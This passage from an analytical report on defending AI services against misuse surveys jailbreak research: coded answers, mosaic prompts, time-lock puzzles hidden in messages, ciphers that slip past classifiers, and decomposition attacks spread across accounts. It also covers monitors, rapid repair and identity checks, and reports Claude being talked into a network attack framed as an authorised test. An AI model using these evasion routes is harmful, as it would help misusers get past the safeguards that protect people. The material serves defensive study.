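A second result by Glukhov and colleagues holds even when the length of answers is limited. They assume that a model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, that the user can decode it, and that the filter checks only the coded answer. An answer that looks like a soup recipe could then stand for anything. A filter that has to catch every coded version of a forbidden text must therefore block all answers or none.

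This result applies to filters that check only the answer. It doesn't apply to filters that also read the request, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, because the user has to describe the code in the request. The attack also needs a model that can apply the code accurately, and Glukhov and colleagues note that models often make mistakes at such tasks unless they can use extra software.

Attackers can also avoid asking for anything forbidden. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key, but backup software encrypts files too. A programmer could ask for several ordinary functions in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't stop it without also blocking ordinary requests.

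The attacker has to know which parts to request and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model that supplies single letters provides the parts of every harmful text, but only someone who already has the text could assemble them. Mosaic prompts should therefore help an expert who wants to save time much more than a novice who needs the whole plan explained. That difference may be smaller in practice because, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, the attacker may be able to get the plan from the model too.

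### Puzzles that a weaker filter can't solve

Operators want a filter to use much less computing time than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter can catch every harmful request. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a locked message that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open.

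To open the best-known type of puzzle, a solver squares a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. With n = 33 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 steps. Ten squarings produce 2^1024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, so the answer is 2^4, or 16.

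Real puzzles use an n so large that nobody else can find its two factors. The maker still gets the answer almost immediately, while everyone else has to do all the squarings, perhaps billions of them. As far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides it in the word choices of an innocent-looking message. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then follows the request. A filter with much less time can't distinguish this message from ordinary ones, so it can't block the attack without also blocking ordinary messages.

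The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings, and that the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys the instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues built such a model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be "contrived". They have shown that fast external filters can't protect every possible model, but not whether commercial models have this weakness or how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The proof also does not cover Anthropic's probes, which read the model's internal activity.

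Ball and colleagues reply that attackers have exploited seemingly contrived weaknesses before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from smart contracts, programs that hold digital money, by exploiting a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

Filters that check answers have more information but face a similar limit. A malicious model can write harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. This requires the harm to be hard to recognise, as in a business plan that would quietly exclude certain customers. Ball and colleagues say that a filter on the answers is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise.

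A milder gap between filter and model does occur in practice. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, including 19 that put the text into a cipher, on Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not, so a filter no more capable than Haiku might miss a message that Opus understands. The researchers also sent 25 harmful biology questions through Anthropic's current classifier. Some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of the questions past it, but the classifier stopped many of the other jailbreaks almost every time.

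### Agreeing on what counts as harm

Testers of image classifiers could count wrong labels. For language models, they usually have another model judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong. Many judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. Attackers can also fool a judge, just as they can fool a filter. If a defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, the two will make the same mistakes, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score while letting real attacks through.

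The attacks are hard to define too. Someone who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful answer but learns nothing new. Defences also need to be tested for usefulness, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. People use chatbots for too many things for one test to measure this. Companies update their models without announcement, so a second team may be unable to repeat an experiment.

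Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to stop than altered images, because the defender only has to prevent certain answers, whatever the request. Rando and colleagues respond that a model can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, including by answering a series of smaller questions that look harmless.

The full title of their paper claims that research on attacks against language models is "not making any progress". They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but say that security against the best attack has barely improved. That is probably too pessimistic if making attacks take more effort counts as progress, since the British government's testers recorded a rise in that effort from ten minutes to over seven hours.

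Rando and colleagues want researchers who are trying to understand the problem to study narrower versions of it, as image researchers did. For example, a test might let the attacker add only a fixed number of words. This would make defences easier to compare, but real attackers would have no more reason to respect a word limit than a limit on pixel changes.

### The jailbreak tax

An attacker who gets an answer still needs it to be correct. Researchers can't easily grade instructions for a bomb, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions instead. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and checked those answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

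tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost when a jailbreak is used. It excludes refusals, so it measures only the quality of the answers that the attacker gets. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under one jailbreak, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, accuracy fell to about 8%, a tax of 91%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answer was.

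The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. They rewrote mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug dealing, and the model usually refused to answer them. They then compared its jailbroken answers with its answers to similar problems about unicorns and magic potions. Accuracy was up to 26% lower in the jailbroken answers.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost no less accuracy when jailbroken than smaller ones did. A year later, Zhu and colleagues found that more capable Anthropic models lost less, using five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6, with the longest thinking time, lost 7.7%. Ciphers may explain much of the disagreement, since more capable models are better at decoding them. Several of the jailbreaks Nikolić and colleagues used rewrite or translate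 the question, and a larger model can't recover information that the rewriting has removed.

Small losses in accuracy compound over a long project. If an attacker needs ten correct answers, can't check any of them, and uses a jailbreak that reduces the model's accuracy on each by a fraction L, the chance of getting all ten right is (1 − L)^10 times what it would be without the jailbreak, assuming errors are independent.

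| Model and jailbreak | Accuracy lost per answer | Chance of ten correct answers, compared with no jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, average jailbreak | 33.1% | 1.8% |
| Opus 4.6, average jailbreak | 7.7% | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 2% | 82% |

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated attack that searches for a prefix that gets a question past the classifier. The question stays the same, which probably explains the small loss. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers, the attack got 23 to 25 of the 25 harmful biology questions through. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe.

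The tax may still matter for harder work. Performance generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. But an attacker can choose the jailbreak with the lowest tax, so an average over many jailbreaks overstates how much the tax helps the defender.

The operator can also check the answer before the user gets it. A poem may disguise the request, but usable instructions have to name the materials and steps, unless the model encodes the answer too. An Anthropic spokesperson said in the New York Times report carried by The Indian Express that the company's protections have many layers and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". This is true of a poem that gets past only the model's training, but not of a request adapted to all the layers.

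### What an attacker can still overload

A software filter doesn't run out as a stock of interceptors does, but the people who review its alarms can be overwhelmed, as YouTube's reviewers were after the Christchurch shootings. According to The Indian Express, AI companies have to track a high volume of activity around the world to find misuse, and they worry about banning legitimate users.

Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day and sends one in 2,000 to reviewers. At five minutes each, those 5,000 exchanges take about 417 hours, or a day's work for 52 people. An attacker who adds 5,000 suspicious requests at two cents each spends $100 and doubles the work. If reviewers cost $30 an hour, the operator spends another $12,500, or $125 for each dollar the attacker spends. The equivalent figure for a bare warhead was $14. These prices are invented. The operator could also cut the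 cost by reviewing all the requests from one account together, in which case the attacker would need many accounts.

Attackers would find it harder to gain much by overloading the filter's computers. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the first stage normally sends 5.5% of exchanges to the expensive second stage. If attackers produced a tenth of all traffic and all their messages triggered the first stage, that share would rise to about 15%. But the whole filter normally adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model, so answering the extra messages would cost far more than checking them. If the filter fell behind, the operator could also delay its answers to users, an option missile crews don't have with an incoming warhead.

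If a service wrongly refuses one harmless message in 2,000, somebody who sends 20 a day will be refused about every 100 days. At one in 100, that will happen every five days, and many users would probably switch to another chatbot. Refusals can also reduce safety. The article in The Indian Express describes how the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by presenting the attack as an authorised test. Anthropic had not fixed the problem weeks after LayerX reported it. Blocking such requests might stop some criminals, but it could also stop companies from testing their own defences.

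Anthropic made the opposite choice when it repaired Fable 5, and its new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. If an operator blocks a wider range of requests each time somebody reports a new wording, attackers can make the service worse for everyone else without getting a dangerous answer.

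## What shifts the balance towards the defender of an AI service

An operator that doesn't want to refuse more harmless requests can spend more on its defences instead, but attackers can spend more too. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who gains when both sides increase their investment together. In two of the conflicts it models, ground invasions and the search for software flaws, rising investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

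Their software model starts with a program that has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds D, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The average number of flaws that the attacker can use is

A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
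| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort on both sides mostly gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further effort on both sides leaves the attacker fewer to use. But this comes too late for a defender who can't tolerate a single failure. If each side finds 99 of 100 flaws, there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed.

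Missile defence probably never reaches the stage at which growth on both sides helps the defender. Two interceptors per missile, each with a 70% chance of a hit, let through on average 1.8 missiles out of 20 and 18 out of 200. To stop a larger share at the same ratio, the defender would need enough interceptors in the sky to block every path to the target. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

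The software model only partly fits misuse filters. It assumes a fixed number of flaws, but nobody knows how many techniques can get past a filter, and each new AI model or retrained filter may add some. It also assumes that repairs are complete and have no downside for users, but Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 was not quite complete and caused more false refusals.

Another assumption is that the two sides search independently. This is too pessimistic for an operator that runs the same automated attacks as its opponents, because their findings will overlap more. If each side finds 25 flaws, about six will be the same by chance, leaving the attacker with 19 that the operator hasn't found. If 15 are the same, the attacker has ten. Greater investment is therefore most likely to favour the defender in a narrow area such as biological weapons, where the operator can search thoroughly and refuse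 borderline questions without troubling many people.

### Nine cases side by side

| Case | What is scarce | Cost of one more attempt, attacker / defender | Feedback to the attacker | Is one success enough? | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range nuclear missiles | Interceptors | $20 million / $280 million | Little before a war | Yes | Years |
| Iran and Ukraine wars | Interceptors and factory capacity | One missile / $4 million or more | Visible damage | No, damage adds up | Three or four years for new stock |
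| Spam | Paying customers | Almost nothing / almost nothing | Whether test messages arrive | No for adverts, yes for a forged invoice | Hours for a blocklist |
| Image classifiers | Computing time for training | A little computing / almost nothing | The effect of every pixel | Yes, for each picture | A new training run |
| Christchurch video | Reviewers' time | Minutes of editing / minutes of review | Whether the copy stays up | No, the aim is a large audience | Hours for each new version |
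| Twelve retested defences | Tolerance for false alarms | Almost nothing / almost nothing | Verdicts, sometimes scores | Yes | No repair during the tests |
| Repeated prompt injections | Accounts, if the operator bans them | Almost nothing / almost nothing | Whether the attack worked | Usually | No repair during the tests |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Expert time | Almost nothing per query, hours per new technique / about 1% more computing | Blocked or answered | No, a novice needs many answers | Unknown if nobody reports the technique |
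| Claude Fable 5 | Time to judge the report | Almost nothing / almost nothing, until officials intervened | A notice when the filter acts | Disputed | At most 18 days |

The price of an attempt matters most for missiles. In the software cases, an attempt costs both sides so little that the outcome depends more on what the attacker learns from it, how many successes the attacker needs, and whether the defence changes. Attackers did best against image classifiers and the twelve language-model defences, where they had plenty of feedback, needed only one success, and faced a defence that did not change. Pharmacy spammers, who needed millions of deliveries and faced blocklists that adapted within hours, earned very little.

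The Christchurch video is an exception to this pattern. The people spreading it also needed many successes, and Facebook could add a new version's fingerprint within hours, but that was too slow because so many people shared the footage on the first day. Repair time therefore has to be compared with the time the attacker needs. Comparing these cases is also somewhat unfair to language models, because two of their four cases come from tests in which the operator could not ban anyone or fix anything.

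### Watching accounts as well as messages

An AI company can judge an account by its record, as mail providers judge a sender by reputation. This helps against an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, unless the attacker also spreads them across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a real campaign against thirty targets, which Anthropic identified by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

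One system looks for connections between requests while an attack is under way. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar earlier ones from any account. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

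In simulated traffic, this monitor detected attacks spread across several accounts about 30% earlier than a monitor that read each conversation separately. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same text on different accounts. But the main tests mixed the attacks with only 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, and the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. A large chatbot service probably has a far higher proportion of harmless traffic.

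Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that no monitor that relies on the requests and the known links between accounts can reliably stop attackers who can retry and use accounts the operator cannot connect, while refusing few harmless requests. They tested ten monitoring policies, allowing each to refuse 1% of harmless requests that resembled the attacker's and 0.5% of other traffic. Each policy either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks.

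The two results are compatible. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built works when an attacker's requests resemble each other more than they resemble everyone else's. The proof by Sun and colleagues applies when many innocent people make the same requests as the attacker and also look like new users. Public data don't show how common that is, so an operator would have to check its own logs. In both cases, the monitor is more useful if new accounts are hard to get.

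### Checking who is asking

A provider can make accounts harder to get by verifying the people behind them. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security researchers who need abilities that ordinary accounts don't have. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could show that they defend computer systems.

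Individual members must pass a government ID check and have a hardware security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key is a small device that proves the account's owner is present, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. Members without one return to standard access. Biometric Update gave the deadline as 1 September 2026, but OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists 1 October for existing users, so the company may have extended it. According to the help page, users may only make requests involving systems they own or have permission to test.

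Verification greatly raises the attacker's costs. In the earlier model of cost per success, if a replacement account costs $500 instead of $10, an attack that works one time in a thousand costs about $9,800 per success instead of $215. The operator can also relax its filter for verified defenders, so it refuses fewer of them when they ask how a piece of malware works.

The main objection is that an ID check shows who somebody is, but an operator also needs to know what that person will do. A verified researcher can misuse the access or lend it to somebody else. Vetting organisations is no easier. American officials suspected a company on Anthropic's list for Mythos of ties to China. Sun and colleagues recommend stronger links between accounts and people, but accept that these reduce access and privacy. A student without the right documents, or a researcher whose government would punish the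 work, may have to stay with the standard model. There is still little public evidence on how much misuse these checks prevent, but they are better suited to abilities that few people need than to a whole chatbot.

### Repairing after the first few attacks

An operator that can't stop every new technique can try to stop each one soon after it appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak. They showed the defender one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers retrained a filter on these imitations and harmless messages.

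The retrained filter cut the success rate of the same six techniques by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. Without the imitations, the average success rate across both groups was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly. A cheaper method, in which a language model wrote text patterns for the system to block, also worked well on the original techniques, but its effectiveness dropped more on the altered ones.

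This was a static test, because the researchers did not try the altered versions against the retrained filter while preparing them. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the repair method may be able to design techniques that exploit it. They assume that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the hardest part when an attacker keeps the technique private.

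Later systems have done the same with more kinds of attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learns from jailbreaks unlike those in its training data. The filter reached its best result after a median of two updates, but the slowest case took 38.

The most practical evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a filter to businesses. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report that Sangfor's staff used to take a few days to two weeks to deal with a new threat, and could handle three or four a month. Since April 2026, programs have written about 4,000 training examples for each threat, half of them harmless, focusing on examples the current filter gets wrong. An update now takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without anyone having to take over.

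These are the company's own figures, and they count time only from when staff have confirmed the threat. Even if the company noticed each technique immediately, an attacker who needed seven hours to find a new one would have a working technique 70% to 77% of the time, because repairs take 16 to 24 hours. The system also needs at least 30 examples to start. A technique that spreads on a forum will soon produce that many, but a group planning one attack may never send 30 messages.

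Quick repair therefore suits misuse in which each failure does limited harm, such as fraud or spam. Peng and colleagues say that it may not be enough on its own when a single answer can cause great damage. It could still help against a weapons project that takes weeks of questions, because the operator has time to close the gap before the attacker finishes.

### Less feedback and different evidence

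An operator can slow attackers by telling them less. In one test by Sun and colleagues, attackers who learned only whether each request was allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers who used a fixed approach. The attacker also learns something from every decision, while the operator seldom finds out whether a refusal was correct.

Withholding confidence scores and detailed explanations does little harm to honest users. Hiding the refusal itself is harder to justify. An operator could give a deliberately vague answer without saying so, and a novice who can't check instructions for a weapon might waste weeks on it, but so might a chemistry student with a legitimate question. Delaying bans is a milder option. If the operator closes suspicious accounts a day later, attackers can't easily tell which message triggered the ban, but they have an extra day to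 continue.

Adding layers also helps most when they use different evidence, as Anthropic's probe and separate classifier do. An identity check, a payment record or a log of an agent's actions differs even more, because rewording a request doesn't alter any of them. Sun and colleagues show formally that a program analysing requests, however sophisticated, can't recover a fact that the requests don't contain, such as who is behind two accounts.

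Each extra layer also adds mistaken refusals. If three layers each refuse one harmless request in 2,000, and never the same one, the service refuses about one in 670. The operator can avoid many of these refusals by reviewing the account when a signal is weak, instead of refusing the request, if it has the staff to do so.

### Secrecy and outside testing

Several of these measures work better if attackers don't know the details. In tests of MELON, keeping the defence secret cut an automated attack's success rate from 95% to 76%. But a defence that fails about three times in four while still secret needs more work, and its builders will learn this only if somebody attacks it seriously.

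Brown and colleagues let red-teamers study every part of their monitor for two months, which made it more robust. An AI company can give red-teamers the same access under a confidentiality agreement while keeping its current thresholds and newest training examples from the public. It should change them from time to time, since attackers will gradually work them out.

Customers and governments have to take the results of confidential tests on trust, and a company can choose friendly testers or keep quiet about a bad report. It could publish the hours each successful attack took, the false positive rate and the time to repair, none of which reveals how to get past the filter. But if companies differ widely, attackers could use even these figures to choose which service to try first.

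### Where blocked users go

Somebody whom one service refuses can try another, less protected one. If a share s of blocked users switch to a different model, and that model gives them a fraction r of the help they wanted, a filter that blocks a share b of misuse prevents only

b × (1 − s × r)

of it. For example, a filter that blocks 90% of misuse prevents 54% if half the blocked users switch to a model that is 80% as useful. If all of them switch to an equally good model, it prevents nothing. Nobody knows the true value of s. Some people will give up, but switching doesn't take much skill, because hosting companies rent out access to open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

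Evidence on r is better, at least for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which it rated the most capable open model at hacking at the time of testing. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. For AI abilities in general, AISI cites outside data that put the gap at four to eight months.

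Open models were also cheaper. A long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers. No staff were defending the network. AISI treats this part of the evidence as weaker because it comes from only a few simulations. It also says the results don't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump it saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

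Open models lag the newest models by a few months, so a filter does the most good when it protects abilities that only the newest models have. For anything an open model already does well, strict filtering mainly inconveniences honest users. But attackers can also combine an open model with a protected one. Brown and colleagues gave a set of difficult hacking exercises to gpt-oss-120b, an open model, which solved none of them alone but 37% to 40% when it could delegate parts of the work to the stronger GPT-5.2. A company therefore can't assume that its model is of no use to attackers who already have a weaker one.

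The delay helps more if people who protect computer systems use it to prepare with the strongest closed models. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if each side finds 25 of a program's 100 flaws, the attacker has about 19 that the defender hasn't found. If early access lets the defender find 75 while the attacker still finds 25, that number falls to about six. But the model assumes that defenders repair every flaw immediately after finding it, and a company that takes a year to install updates will lose the whole advantage.
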